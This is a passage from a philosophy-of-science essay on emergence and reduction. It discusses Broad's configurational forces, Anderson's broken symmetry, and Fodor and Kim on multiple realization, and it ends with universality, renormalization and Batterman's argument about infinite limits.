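Like the factor σ in Carroll and Parola's rule, the last term is zero until the particle joins the right kind of structure. The term is compatible with Newton's second law, which relates the total force to the acceleration whatever the source of the forces. It is also compatible with the conservation of energy, since a particle might carry potential energy that only the right structure releases. Alexander Bain, a follower of Mill, argued in 1870 that new forces of this sort need not violate the conservation of energy. Quantum mechanics does not exclude such a term either. To use Schrödinger's equation, physicists must first supply an expression for the energy of the system, called the Hamiltonian, and the equation does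 not forbid a term that applies only to molecules or cells.

This translation answers the suspicion of incoherence, at least for behaviour. The arrangement of the parts fixes what the whole does because a law of nature connects the two. The archangel cannot deduce the result because that law has no effect in anything simpler. *The philosophical complaint against emergence* raises the subtler doubt that a theory can be free of contradiction without describing anything that could really happen. But at this stage a physical hypothesis seems to need only a consistent place in the equations, and after that it needs evidence.

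The view predicts that electrons in some complex wholes, perhaps large molecules or living cells, do not move as the laws established in simpler systems imply. Physicists know how charges attract and repel from experiments on much simpler things. If they calculate what those laws imply for an electron in a complex whole, a mechanist expects the result to match measurements more closely as the calculation improves. An emergentist expects a difference that remains however good the calculation gets, and that appears only in wholes of a certain kind. On this view, the familiar laws need not be false in such a whole, since the charges may attract one another exactly as before, but something else also affects the electron's motion.

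McLaughlin finds "not a scintilla of evidence" for such forces in chemistry, biology or psychology, and says that on current evidence the view's main doctrines seem "kooky". But the idea was reasonable when Mill and Broad wrote. As late as 1909 the chemist Walter Nernst thought that chemical bonding probably involved a non-electrical force somewhat like gravity. Within a few years of Broad's book, physicists began using quantum mechanics to explain bonding by the electrical properties of electrons and nuclei, and Broad lost what he had called his most plausible example. Molecular biology later similarly weakened the case for emergent laws of life.

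Hilbert and Sartenaer dispute the history. They find that philosophers fiercely attacked emergentism in the 1920s and 1930s, calling it inconsistent and complaining above all that nobody had given a convincing reason to believe it. But many scientists of the time thought quantum mechanics favoured it. Niels Bohr wrote in 1933 that biologists must accept the existence of life as an elementary fact that nobody can explain. Their account may well be the better explanation of why emergentism went out of fashion, but it does not supply evidence for emergentism, and it leaves aside McLaughlin's claim that configurational forces do not exist.

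### Whether the new power collapses into the parts

Another objection, known as the collapse objection, would make evidence beside the point. It aims to show that no whole could have a new power in the first place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy O'Connor, himself a defender of emergence, introduced it in 1994. In outline it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that particles in arrangement R form a whole with a power that no simpler group has, for example the power to push nearby electrons sideways.
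2. The parts fix the whole, so whenever such particles stand in arrangement R, the whole has the power.
3. The particles must therefore always have had a disposition to produce this power when they stand in arrangement R.
4. A complete account of the particles includes all their dispositions.
5. So a complete account of the particles already includes the power, and the whole adds nothing new.

O'Connor replies that a disposition to produce a power is different from the power itself, so step 5 does not follow. Two parents may be able to produce a child who plays the violin although neither can play it. Umut Baysan and Jessica Wilson argued in 2017 that the collapse can be blocked in several ways. One is to distinguish having a power directly from having it indirectly. The whole pushes electrons directly, and the particles can be said to push them only because they belong to the whole. Another,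 which Wilson had proposed earlier, is to ask which basic interactions a power depends on. If gravity and electromagnetism would never give anything the power to push electrons sideways, then that power is new relative to them, whether we assign it to the whole or to the parts.

Wilson's point about interactions seems the most useful, because it shows how little the objection changes. In step 4, the archangel knows what electrons do inside a cell as part of knowing what electrons are. Broad's definition rules this out, since it allows only knowledge of the parts in isolation and in other kinds of whole. Broad anticipated this issue. He noted that we can say either that atoms have "latent" properties, which appear only in a certain compound, or that the compound has its own law of composition, and he considered the two descriptions equivalent in practice. The electrons move in the same unexpected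 way on either description.

O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong add two reasons for assigning the power to the whole. First, a list of special dispositions for every particle in every relevant structure would be long and disunified, while a single property of the whole might explain the same movements neatly. Second, a structure might produce a new state of the whole only sometimes, by chance, with nothing in the particles to mark the difference, and that state might later move some of the particles. Anyone who recognises only the particles would then have to say that the earlier event acts directly across a gap in time.

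### Later versions

O'Connor and Wong developed their own version in 2005. On Broad's view, a law of nature ties the emergent property to the arrangement of the parts at each moment. For O'Connor and Wong, the parts cause the emergent state, which takes time, and they do so only once they are organised in the right way. An observer who knew everything that happened in the universe before the first such structure formed would have no idea that the emergent state would appear. The parts would already have had the disposition to produce it, as basic as mass and charge, but nothing would yet have triggered it. If the causing involves chance, identical arrangements could differ in their emergent properties, and supervenience would fail.

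In a 2016 book, Carl Gillett attributes the new powers to the parts. In his theory, a property of a whole is strongly emergent if it makes the parts have powers they would not have under the laws that govern simpler groups. The whole does this without pushing or pulling anything. The crowded cells that survive only inside a glider are a simple illustration of this. Gillett calls the relation "non-productive" determination, and Hilbert and Sartenaer call his idea elusive. He claims only that some scientists who study complex systems seriously propose real cases, not that anyone has established one.

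In *Metaphysical Emergence* (2021), Jessica Wilson defines emergence by comparing the powers of a whole's feature, one by one, with those of the physical state it depends on. The feature is weakly emergent if it has only some of that state's powers, and strongly emergent if it has at least one power the state lacks. The definition does not depend on surprise or on what anyone could deduce, so it avoids the ambiguity in Broad's talk of knowledge. The book also defends libertarian free will, the view that people make free choices that earlier causes do not settle. McLaughlin's *Wilson on Metaphysical Emergence* (2024) critically examines that defence and Wilson's account of how each kind of emergence relates to physicalism, the thesis that everything in nature is ultimately physical.

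David Yates argues that the bent shape of a water molecule is a property of the whole molecule and gives it powers that its atoms do not have. The bend leaves one side of the molecule slightly positive and the other slightly negative. This imbalance, called a dipole moment, makes water molecules line up in an electric field and helps make water liquid at room temperature. But the shape is just the positions of the atoms, which any reductionist includes under "arrangement". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is not clear whether explaining each event entirely in terms of particles and their relations would leave anything out. Yates's example does not require any electron to depart from the laws that hold elsewhere.

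Defenders of new basic laws sometimes point out that physicists have had to add laws before, as they did for electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force. This precedent shows that evidence can justify adding basic laws. It gives less support to laws that apply only above some degree of complexity, since electromagnetism and the weak force both act on single elementary particles.

Interest has therefore mostly moved to consciousness, which Chalmers thinks is the only clear case of strong emergence. His claim is closer to what Broad said about the smell of ammonia than to what Broad said about silver chloride. Chalmers has expressed sympathy for one version, which holds that brain processes produce experiences by a law of nature and that the experiences have no effects. No measurement of particles could count against this version. But it has the odd implication that the smell of ammonia plays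 no part in producing a person's belief that ammonia smells pungent. Anyone who holds that the smell helps produce the belief, through a power that the brain's particles do not supply, is committed to something like configurational forces, whose effects should be detectable in the brain's electrons.

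## Anderson's view: the same basic laws, with new ones needed at each stage

In *More Is Different*, a four-page paper in *Science*, Anderson (1972) rejected configurational forces but still denied that chemistry is only physics with more particles. He worked on solids and magnets at Bell Laboratories and shared the 1977 Nobel Prize in Physics.

Anderson began by saying that he "fully" accepted reductionism. He objected to a conclusion people drew from it, that only scientists who study the fundamental laws are doing fundamental work. The physicist Victor Weisskopf had divided research into "intensive" work, which looks for fundamental laws, and "extensive" work, which explains things by laws already known. At a recent meeting on fundamental problems in the physics of solids and liquids, Anderson had heard a leading materials scientist quote Weisskopf and suggest that few such problems, if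 any, were left.

### Tracing down and building up

Physicists can trace the behaviour of a metal down to electrons and nuclei, but that doesn't mean they could work out the metal's behaviour from the laws of electrons and nuclei. Anderson called the belief that they could the "constructionist" hypothesis. He thought it failed because large, complex collections of particles do not behave like a simple extrapolation from a few. Similarly, in the Game of Life, Conway's group found the first glider by working through the R pentomino by hand and noticing that a piece of it was moving away, which nobody had predicted from the rules.

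Anderson ranked the sciences as follows. The things that each science on the left studies obey the laws of the science on the right.

| Science | Obeys the laws of |
|---|---|
| Solid-state or many-body physics | Elementary particle physics |
| Chemistry | Many-body physics |
| Molecular biology | Chemistry |
| Cell biology | Molecular biology |
| Psychology | Physiology |
| Social sciences | Psychology |

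A reductionist could have drawn up the same table, but Anderson denied that any science in the left column is just an application of the one beside it. He wrote that each stage needs "entirely new laws, concepts, and generalizations", and that finding them takes as much creativity as the previous stage did. Researchers in his field had begun to explain how such changes from one stage to the next come about, in a theory they called *broken symmetry*.

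### From ammonia to the superconductor

A law has a symmetry if some change of viewpoint makes no difference to it. The laws that matter for chemistry, for example, are the same in a mirror and in every place and direction. The things that obey these laws can have less symmetry than the laws do. *From BCS to the LHC* (Weinberg, 2008) explains this with a magnet. The laws that govern its atoms are the same in every direction, but below a critical temperature the atoms' spins all line up in one direction or another, which breaks the symmetry.

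Anderson started with the ammonia molecule, which he had worked on as a graduate student. Chemists describe it as a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom above a triangle of three hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen end is negative and the hydrogen end positive, so the pyramid has an electric dipole moment. Anderson found this very strange, because a professor was teaching him at the time that nothing has one. The professor's claim covered only *stationary* states, which do not change in time, and the pyramid is not stationary. Quantum tunnelling, which lets a particle pass through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb, carries the nitrogen through the triangle and inverts the pyramid about 3 × 10¹⁰ times a second. A stationary state has to combine the pyramid and its inverse in equal parts, so it has the same symmetry as the laws and no dipole moment.

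Anderson's next example was hydrogen phosphide, or phosphine (PH₃), which has the same shape as ammonia but is twice as heavy. He wrote that it inverts at a tenth of ammonia's rate, which was badly wrong. According to Sousa-Silva, Tennyson and Yurchenko (2016), in *Tunnelling splitting in the phosphine molecule*, nobody had observed the inversion in more than 80 years of trying. Their calculation from Schrödinger's equation works out to at most about three inversions a second for a molecule in its lowest state, some ten billion times slower than ammonia.

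A rough estimate explains the size of the drop. The rate of tunnelling is proportional to e^(−S), where S grows with the width of the barrier and with the square roots of its height and of the mass that has to move. For ammonia, S is about 6. Phosphine's barrier is nearly seven times as high, by McKenzie's figures, and about twice as wide because the pyramid is twice as tall. S is therefore roughly five times larger, and e⁻³⁰ is about 26 billion times smaller than e⁻⁶. So under the same equation, a moderate change in the molecule produces an enormous change in its behaviour. Sousa-Silva and colleagues also found that phosphine should invert much faster when it vibrates, reaching about 500 million times a second with seven units of energy in its bending motion. They expect modern instruments to be able to detect inversion in such states.

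In phosphorus trifluoride (PF₃), fluorine atoms replace the much lighter hydrogen. Anderson was sure that in theory it would invert in a reasonable time, though nobody had seen it do so at a measurable rate. That was probably far too optimistic, given how slowly phosphine inverts. He thought it no longer made sense to expect any inversion in a sugar of about 40 atoms. Living things make each sugar in only one of its two mirror-image forms, and at ordinary temperatures neither tunnelling nor heat ever turns one form into the other. Chemists who make the same sugar near equilibrium get equal amounts of both, so the mirror symmetry of the laws still holds on average. Anderson wrote that for the single molecule the symmetry laws "have been, not repealed, but broken".

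Along this series, the time to invert goes from a few hundred-billionths of a second to a large fraction of a second to longer than anyone could wait. The useful description changes with it. A physicist has to treat an isolated ammonia molecule as a combination of two pyramids, while a chemist can treat a sugar molecule as simply left-handed or right-handed. Surroundings matter as well as size. McKenzie points out that in a warm or dense gas, outside disturbances destroy the combination even in ammonia, which then has a definite shape like most molecules. Schrödinger's equation still applies to all these molecules, with the same electrical attractions and repulsions and no extra term at 40 atoms.

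Anderson then moved on to crystals. In some of them, each repeating unit has a dipole moment, and the crystal with all its moments reversed has exactly the same energy. But the crystal is so large that no quantum or thermal process would reverse it in a time comparable to the age of the universe. Every crystal also breaks a more basic symmetry, because the laws treat all points in space alike but the atoms sit only at some of them. The atoms have less energy when they keep fixed positions relative to one another, so the whole body responds to a push on one end. This response gives rise to rigidity and sound waves in solids.

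The last case in the series is the superconductor, a material that carries electric current with no resistance when it is cold enough. The symmetry it breaks is harder to picture because it concerns the phase of the electrons' quantum waves, not their places or directions. Anderson noted that physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity about 30 years before they explained it. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer (BCS) did so in 1957. Before then, as Weinberg recalls, it was not clear that the known laws would be enough, and in 1933 Walter Meissner was still asking whether the familiar charged particles carried the current. BCS showed that no new particles or forces were needed. Superconductivity would have been a good place to find new basic laws if such laws had entered with large numbers of particles.

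Weinberg adds a point that supports Anderson. The BCS model is an approximation, so it cannot explain why a superconductor's resistance is exactly zero. The broken symmetry does explain it, whatever mechanism breaks the symmetry. So a principle about the whole material explains something that the detailed model of its electrons does not. But the symmetry belongs to the basic laws, so the principle is hardly independent of them.

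### Hard to find, or impossible to derive

By saying that each stage needs new laws, Anderson might have meant that these laws cannot be derived from the basic ones even in principle, or only that people have to discover them by studying the larger things. His examples support only the second reading. Quantum mechanics itself implies that ammonia inverts quickly and that a large sugar molecule practically never does. Physicists took 30 years to explain superconductivity, but they did so using known laws.

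Anderson's wording fits this. Towards the end of the article he wrote that synthesis, or building a whole up from its parts, "is expected to be all but impossible". Shortly before, he wrote that the role of broken symmetry in lifeless matter was "now understood, at least in principle". The two statements are compatible if the first is about predicting a whole that nobody has seen yet and the second is about explaining one that people already know. Broad's archangel has unlimited time and needs no inspiration, so the failure of the constructionist hypothesis would not stop it.

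Anderson offered two harder challenges. The first was to predict ammonia's inversion from quantum mechanics without using the pyramid, given that no stationary state has that shape. This is difficult for people because they need the picture to get started. But according to McKenzie, the symmetrical state of ammonia gives a probability for each arrangement of the nuclei, and these probabilities have two equal peaks, one at each of the two pyramidal arrangements. Someone who solved the Schrödinger equation without knowing about the pyramid would therefore find it in the solution.

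The other challenge concerned atomic nuclei, some of which behave like spinning footballs. Anderson argued that a few whirling particles do not define a football, and that the shape becomes exact only for an infinitely large body. To derive this shape from the particles, a physicist would have to solve a problem with infinitely many of them and then apply the result to a finite nucleus. The archangel could skip this by solving the equations for the two hundred or so particles in a real nucleus, which would give the pattern of energies that physicists explain with the football shape.

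How surprising a phenomenon seems depends on what the observer is used to. Anderson suggested that an intelligent being made of gas might find an ordinary crystal more baffling than superfluid helium, a liquid that flows without friction.

More recently, Krakauer (2023), in *Symmetry–simplicity, broken symmetry–complexity*, points out that Anderson's word "obey" does not mean "determine". The laws treat the two mirror-image forms of an amino acid alike, so they cannot determine that life on Earth uses one and not the other. The same is true of the size of the Earth's orbit, which Weinberg set aside as a historical accident. The basic laws do imply that a large molecule will keep whichever form it has, and the earlier arrangement of the particles settles which one that is, so no higher-level law is needed. Physicists still dispute how quantum mechanics, which allows combinations of both forms,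 leads to one definite outcome. But the same problem comes up when someone measures a single electron, so it concerns the basic laws, not complexity.

Some of Anderson's admirers attribute a stronger claim to him than he made in 1972. In their memoir *Philip Warren Anderson*, the physicists Chandra, Coleman and Yu (2025) summarize his article as arguing that emergent phenomena "cannot be deduced from their fundamental parts". The word "emergence" does not appear in Anderson's article. The abstract of *Fifty years of 'More is different'* (2022) makes the more careful claim that "we cannot infer the field of chemistry from our knowledge of physics". If "we" means human scientists, that is what Anderson argued.

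Anderson later went further. In 1995 he wrote that emergent phenomena do not violate the microscopic laws but do not appear to be logical consequences of them either (quoted in the 2011 blog post *Laws of complexity are emergent*). His reason was that the same phenomenon can occur in very different materials. This does not show that the phenomenon fails to follow from the microscopic laws, since a theorem that follows from several different sets of axioms still follows from each of them.

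According to *From Statistical Physics to Social Sciences* (2023), the text of a talk in Anderson's memory, Broad had proposed emergence in almost the same terms fifty years earlier, and Anderson's contribution was a specific mechanism. That mechanism matters more than this suggests, because Anderson used it to describe how the laws of simple things lead to rigid crystals and left-handed molecules, so Broad's kind of emergence is no longer needed for those cases. *Simple Lessons from Complexity* (Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, 1999) similarly concluded that years of research on complex systems had produced lessons about how to study them but no new laws of physics.

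The argument's reach beyond physics is less clear. Anderson's worked examples are all molecules, nuclei and lifeless solids and liquids, and he called his remarks about life speculation. He noted that DNA is regular like a crystal, but that its units vary and so can carry information, and that many living processes pulse regularly in time. He did not know whether life required any further breaking of symmetry, and he allowed that there might be no useful parallel between the simple cases and the truly complex ones. Rizi likewise holds that broken symmetry underlies some emergent behaviour but not all, and that the origin of life does not neatly match what physicists call a change of state. Even boiling, which turns a liquid into something very different, breaks no symmetry. The philosopher Don Howard doubted that the behaviour of solids and liquids is emergent relative to particle physics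 at all, and in *Reduction and Emergence in the Physical Sciences* (2003) he warned against extrapolating from such cases to biology. So Anderson was generalizing from physics when he said that biology is not applied chemistry. Biologists may well need concepts of their own, but broken symmetry does not show that they do.

### What Anderson and Weinberg disagreed about

Anderson and Weinberg agreed that the same laws govern everything and that nobody could in practice rebuild the world from them. They disagreed about which research counts as fundamental. In *Is Complexity Physics?* (1991), Anderson called his 1972 article an early manifesto for a "quiet revolution" in which physicists studied how complexity develops out of simplicity. He quoted two particle physicists who had written in The New York Times that other branches of physics only apply fundamental laws known since the 1920s, and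 asked what broken symmetry is if it is not fundamental.

Weinberg and Anderson also disagreed about funding a giant particle accelerator, and at the same Senate hearing Weinberg testified for it and Anderson against. Anderson and his allies argued that its discoveries were unlikely to help explain phenomena like superconductivity. Weinberg thought this "certainly true" but beside the point, because particle physicists were looking for the simple theory that accounts for everything else. He remembered Anderson's testimony as so honest that it probably helped the accelerator more than it hurt it, though Congress later cancelled the project.

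Weinberg considers research fundamental if it gets closer to where his arrows of explanation converge, while Anderson considers it fundamental if it finds principles that nobody could have deduced from what was known before. A person can accept both standards, and neither implies that electrons follow different basic laws in a crystal. Anderson later told Physics Today, in *Questions and answers with Philip W. Anderson*, that the article had been an attack on naive reductionism. He named Stephen Hawking and David Gross as current promoters of that philosophy, and said that Weinberg promoted it "much more subtly and eloquently".

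The history of broken symmetry gives Anderson's standard some support. In 1972 he noted that particle physicists had borrowed the idea, and he left open whether the analogy was deep or specious. It turned out to be deep. Weinberg describes how the idea passed from superconductors into particle physics and became part of his theory of the weak nuclear force. At first, a theorem Weinberg had helped to prove stood in the way, because it seemed to require massless particles that experiments had ruled out. Anderson argued from the example of superconductors that the theorem had an exception, but particle theorists generally ignored him. Peter Higgs and others later found the exception for themselves, and Weinberg acknowledged that Anderson had been right.

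## Laws that hold whatever the parts are made of

Anderson came to doubt that emergent phenomena follow from the microscopic laws because the same phenomenon can occur in very different materials. Philosophers had already used that observation to argue against reductionism. Hilary Putnam did so from 1967 on, and Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) gave the argument its standard form. The "special sciences" are all the sciences except basic physics. Fodor was willing to grant that every event in a brain or a bank is a physical event governed by physical laws, and he appealed to no new forces. But he held that psychology and economics have their own laws, because those laws cover things that may have nothing important in common physically.

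### A square peg and a round hole

Putnam's best-known example is a board with two holes, one a square with 1-inch sides and the other a circle 1 inch across. A rigid cube with 15/16-inch sides fits through the square hole but not the round one. The reason is geometric. As the cube passes through a hole, its centre must at some moment be level with the board, and any flat cut through the centre of a cube has at least the area of one face, here about 0.88 square inches. The round hole has an area of only about 0.79 square inches, so the cube cannot pass through it at any angle.

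With unlimited computing power, someone could get the same result by following each of the 10²³ or more atoms in the peg. Lugg, in *Putnam on reductionism*, reports that in 1973 Putnam allowed for such a deduction but denied that it would explain anything, because it would bury the relevant features in irrelevant information. The geometrical explanation also covers more cases. In 1975 Putnam wrote that it is correct "whether the peg consists of molecules, or continuous rigid substance, or whatever".

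By the standard of Broad's archangel, the peg doesn't count against reductionism, since the archangel could deduce what happens. Lugg similarly replies that reduction requires derivability, not a good explanation. But Putnam also made a stronger claim, that nobody could deduce the laws of capitalist society from the structure of people's brains, because those laws also depend on circumstances that are accidental from the point of view of physics. Lugg answers that the standard successes of reduction depend on such circumstances too. The pressure of a gas depends on its container. The planets obey Kepler's laws only because the Sun happens to be much heavier than they are and they happen to be far apart, yet nobody concludes that Kepler's laws are independent of Newton's.

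Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, thinks that whether the shorter explanation is better is a matter of taste. The peg's colour has nothing to do with why it sticks, but its particles do, and an explanation that tells people more than they wanted to know is still an explanation. The extra detail can also improve predictions. Suppose that cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, and that one gives a smoker a 20% chance of lung cancer and the other 5%. If half of all smokers inhale each, the law about smoking is that it gives people a 12.5% chance, but a doctor who knows which substance a patient inhaled can predict that patient's risk more accurately. The law would also change if manufacturers switched to the milder carcinogen, although the chemistry of both substances would stay the same, and Sober doubts that a figure like this expresses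 a law at all. The philosopher Lauren Ross takes up Sober's causal approach but argues that multiple causes of this sort are common in biology and do pose a problem for reductive explanation.

Haug, in *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details*, disagrees that taste settles which explanation is better. When a very loud shout of "shatter" breaks a wine glass, an explanation that gives the sound's pitch and loudness is better than one that also gives the word's meaning. Haug says an explanation involving the peg is likewise better without the types and angles of its chemical bonds, and would be even if only one material could make a rigid cube.

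The bonds between a square peg's atoms affect whether it fits through a round hole, because they make the peg rigid. A cube of soft foam of the same size would squeeze through. So the material matters, but only through its effect on rigidity. Once we know that the peg is rigid, learning that it is oak or steel doesn't change the prediction, whichever kind of explanation we prefer.

### Money and the missing bridge law

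Fodor argued against reduction by bridge laws, as Nagel described it. Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives a case where such a reduction works perfectly. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. Baking soda is sodium bicarbonate, sour things contain hydrogen ions, and the bubbles are carbon dioxide. Given these identifications, each word in the cooks' law matches one chemical term, and the law follows from chemistry.

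Fodor's counterexample is Gresham's law, which says that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same legal value but one contains more silver, people spend the one with less silver and keep the other. To reduce this law in Nagel's way, we would need a physical description that fits all exchanges of money and nothing else. But some exchanges involve strings of shell beads, some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a cheque. The description would have to be an enormous list of alternatives, and because a bridge law must itself be a law, the list would also have to include every kind of money that people could have but never will. Fodor allowed that physics might have a single term that matches "monetary exchange", but said that this would be "an accident on a cosmic scale". Philosophers use the term *multiple realization* for cases where physically different arrangements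 have the same higher-level property.

Fodor refused to use the list as the bridge because he thought such a list does not name a kind of thing that laws are about. For example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat. But it does not seem to be a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrates or heat. Fodor admitted that nobody is forced to agree, but anyone who allows such laws needs a new account of what makes something a kind.

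Sober writes out the derivation that Fodor rejects. In it, P and Q are higher-level properties, such as "having good and bad money in circulation" and "hoarding the good money". A₁, A₂ and so on are the physical arrangements that amount to P, and B₁, B₂ and so on are those that amount to Q.

1. By the basic laws, A₁ leads to B₁, A₂ leads to B₂, and so on down the list.
2. Something has P exactly when it has A₁ or A₂ or any other arrangement on the first list.
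3. Something has Q exactly when it has B₁ or B₂ or any other arrangement on the second list.
4. Therefore P leads to Q.

The argument is valid, and Sober sees no reason why the word "or" should stop it from explaining anything. The law that water boils at any temperature above 100°C is, in a sense, also a list, since it covers 101°C, 102°C and so on. Fodor had already accepted in 1998 that a list may appear in a bridge law, as long as it also appears in other laws at its own level, as "above 100°C" presumably does.

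Sober seems right that everything here can be derived from the physics, and Fodor did not quite deny it. Fodor thought the point of reduction was to explain how physical mechanisms make events conform to higher-level laws, which scientists can do without matching terms one to one. His economics is therefore irreducible in a much weaker sense than Broad's chemistry, since an archangel who knew the state of every particle in a country could correctly predict which coins people would hoard.

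Fodor's account also explains why basic laws have no exceptions while higher-level laws usually do. A higher-level term corresponds to a list of physical arrangements, and one of them may not produce the result that the higher-level law predicts. If bridge laws instead matched every term exactly, an exception to the higher-level law would have to be an exception to physics or to a bridge law. Suppose that the better of two kinds of money is a food that rots within a week. Nobody can hoard it, so Gresham's law fails, but every molecule in the rotting food has obeyed the laws of chemistry. To remove such exceptions, economists would have to treat every physical form of money as a separate subject, which would leave them no general law to state.

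### Kim's example of jade

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted multiple realization but thought it supported reduction. His main case was pain, which humans, reptiles and perhaps Martians might have in physically different ways. Anyone who builds a machine to feel pain has to give it a physical state that it is in exactly when it is in pain, since otherwise they could not control when the pain occurs. So humans, reptiles and the machine each have their own bridge law linking a physical state to pain, and Kim thought this allowed a separate reduction for each type of structure.

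Kim compared pain in general to jade, a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different compositions and structures. Suppose a geologist measures the density of a thousand pieces of jade and finds that they are all about 3.3 times as dense as water. If every piece happened to be jadeite, the result is not evidence about nephrite, whose density is about 3.0. Evidence from some pieces of jade does not carry over to the others, so there are no real laws about jade, only laws about jadeite and about nephrite. Kim argued that if pain is as mixed as Fodor believes, evidence from humans does not support conclusions about Martians, and kinds like pain are "disqualified as proper scientific kinds".

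This rested on a principle that McClamrock quotes from Kim in *Emergence Unscathed*. It holds that a particular case of pain can cause exactly what the physical state behind it can cause, since any further power would have "magically" emerged. Anyone who rejects new forces should accept this. But the principle does not imply that physically different things must behave differently in every respect. A trader will take either a dollar bill or a string of beads in exchange for a blanket, though only the bill burns. Fodor had already pointed out in 1974 that any two things, however different physically, share countless properties, and asked why some of those should not support laws.

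Fodor answered the jade argument in 1997. He said that jade is just two minerals under one name, so it is no surprise that evidence about one does not carry over to the other. Pain, he argued, is defined by its role, and any state that fills that role counts as pain. Whether evidence about pain in one creature applies to another has to be tested, and psychologists have found many generalizations that carry over.

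This is a good but incomplete answer to the problem Kim had identified. If a thousand different mechanisms all produce the same regularity, either that is a coincidence or there is a reason for it, and Fodor had no reason to offer. *Why is there anything except physics?* (Loewer 2009) takes its title from the question Fodor asked himself at this point, and he admitted that he did not know the answer.

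We can at least guess why beads, coins and cheques can all serve as money. People selected them because they wanted something to trade with, and anything that could not do the job dropped out of use. Selection of this kind does not explain similar cases in lifeless nature. The Brains Blog's *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* objects that even if minds can run on any material, this would not tell us why meteorology, geology and chemistry are sciences in their own right. Physics, however, has its own version of multiple realization, and physicists did find the reason for it.

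### Fluids, magnets and the number 0.326

Seal some carbon dioxide in a strong glass tube, part liquid and part vapour, and warm it. The liquid expands and gets lighter while the vapour above it gets denser. At 31°C the two densities become equal and the surface between them disappears. For water this happens at 374°C. The temperature at which it happens is the *critical temperature*, T_c. Just below it, the difference between the two densities follows a simple law:

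density difference ∝ (T_c − T)^β

The *critical exponent* β, about 0.326, measures how fast the difference in density between a liquid and its vapour shrinks near the critical temperature. Each time we halve the remaining distance to that temperature, the difference shrinks by about 20%. Van der Waals's older theory of liquids and gases implied an exponent of one half, which would make it shrink by 29%. In 1945 the chemist E. A. Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight substances, including neon, nitrogen and methane. After he allowed for their different critical temperatures and densities, the data fell on nearly the same curve, with an exponent close to a third.

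Some magnets have the same exponent. Each atom in these magnets acts like a tiny compass needle that can point only up or down along one axis of the crystal. When the magnet is cold, most of the needles point the same way. As it warms towards its own critical temperature, the excess of one direction over the other vanishes with an exponent of 0.326. A fluid's molecules move around and attract one another electrically, while the magnet's atoms are fixed in a crystal and interact through the quantum mechanics of their electrons. Physicists call this agreement between different systems *universality*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as multiple realization, or something very like it, within physics.

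Physicists explain this with a simple model, the Ising model, which McKenzie calls "emblematic" of emergence in general. It is a grid of sites, each either up or down. Neighbours have less energy when they match, and heat keeps flipping them at random. For a magnet, "up" and "down" are the directions in which each site's magnetism points. For a fluid, "up" means that a small region is full of molecules and "down" that it is nearly empty. Far from the critical temperature, patches of matching sites are a few sites wide. Close to it, there are patches within patches, of all sizes up to very large, and the behaviour of the whole depends on the large ones.

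Leo Kadanoff suggested in 1966 how to exploit this, and Kenneth Wilson turned the suggestion into a method of calculation in the early 1970s. The method, *renormalization*, is a kind of coarse-graining that one repeats many times:

1. *Average over blocks.* Divide the grid into cubes two sites wide, each containing eight sites. Replace each cube with a single site that is up if most of the eight were up and down if most were down, tossing a coin for ties.
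2. *Rescale.* Shrink the picture by half, so that the new sites are as far apart as the old ones were.
3. *Work out the new interactions.* Find how strongly the new sites must affect one another to produce the patterns that are now in the picture. The new strengths will usually differ from the old ones.
4. *Repeat*, and watch what happens to each of the strengths.

Each round reduces the effect of most details, such as whether sites also interact with their second-nearest neighbours or whether the crystal is cubic or hexagonal. These details may matter at the start, but even the most persistent effect falls to about 56% of its previous size each round. After ten rounds, when a single site stands for a cube 1,024 sites wide, about 0.3% of that effect is left.

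Two quantities grow instead, and both fluids and magnets have them. One is any outside influence that favours up over down, which we can set to zero. The other is the distance from the critical temperature, which triples in each round. If the grid was slightly too cold, the coarser picture shows a grid three times further below the critical temperature. The average excess of up over down is also larger in the coarser picture, by a factor of about 1.43.

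These two factors are enough to give the exponent. They tell us that a magnet three times further from its critical temperature has 1.43 times the magnetization. If magnetization goes as the distance to the power β, then 3^β = 1.43, and

β = log 1.43 / log 3 ≈ 0.326

The factors 3 and 1.43 do not depend on the material, because its details no longer matter by the time the factors settle. Provided that the forces have a short range, the factors depend on the number of dimensions and on how many directions each site can choose from. The exponent is 1/8 for a sheet one atom thick and about 0.37 for a magnet whose needles can point in any direction. The critical temperature does depend on the details, which is why the critical temperatures of carbon dioxide and water differ by more than 300 degrees.

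This explains why these physically different things obey one law, and why jade does not behave like this. Carbon dioxide and a magnet differ in ways that averaging removes. A mineral's density depends directly on which atoms it contains and how they are packed, so averaging over larger blocks of jadeite will never turn it into nephrite. The cases also have something physical in common, as Kim demands, but it lies in dimensions, directions and the range of forces rather than the composition of the parts.

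### Sharp transitions in finite samples

The philosopher Robert Batterman has argued since about 2000 that this explanation is not a reduction, because it needs infinitely many particles. Physicists calculate the behaviour of a sample in equilibrium from a sum over all its possible arrangements, where an arrangement with energy E contributes e^(−E/kT). For a finite grid, the sum has finitely many terms. Each term changes smoothly with temperature, so the sum and everything calculated from it do too, but a sharp transition needs a kink or a jump. Only an infinite grid has an exact critical temperature and patches of agreement with no largest size. Although real samples are finite, Batterman concluded that the infinite limit is more than a convenience, because the explanation of universality would be lost without it.

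Jeremy Butterfield replied in *Less is Different* (2011). He granted that the sharp transition appears only in the limit, but held that large finite systems already show the behaviour that needs explaining, and that we can derive it for them. A series of curves illustrates the point. Curve number N stays at −1 until −1/N, climbs in a straight line to +1 at 1/N, and then stays there. None of these curves has a jump, however large N is, but the curve they approach jumps at zero. If we ask only whether there is a jump, something quite new seems to enter at infinity, but every curve from number 1,000 on already has exactly the same height at 0.001 as the limit.

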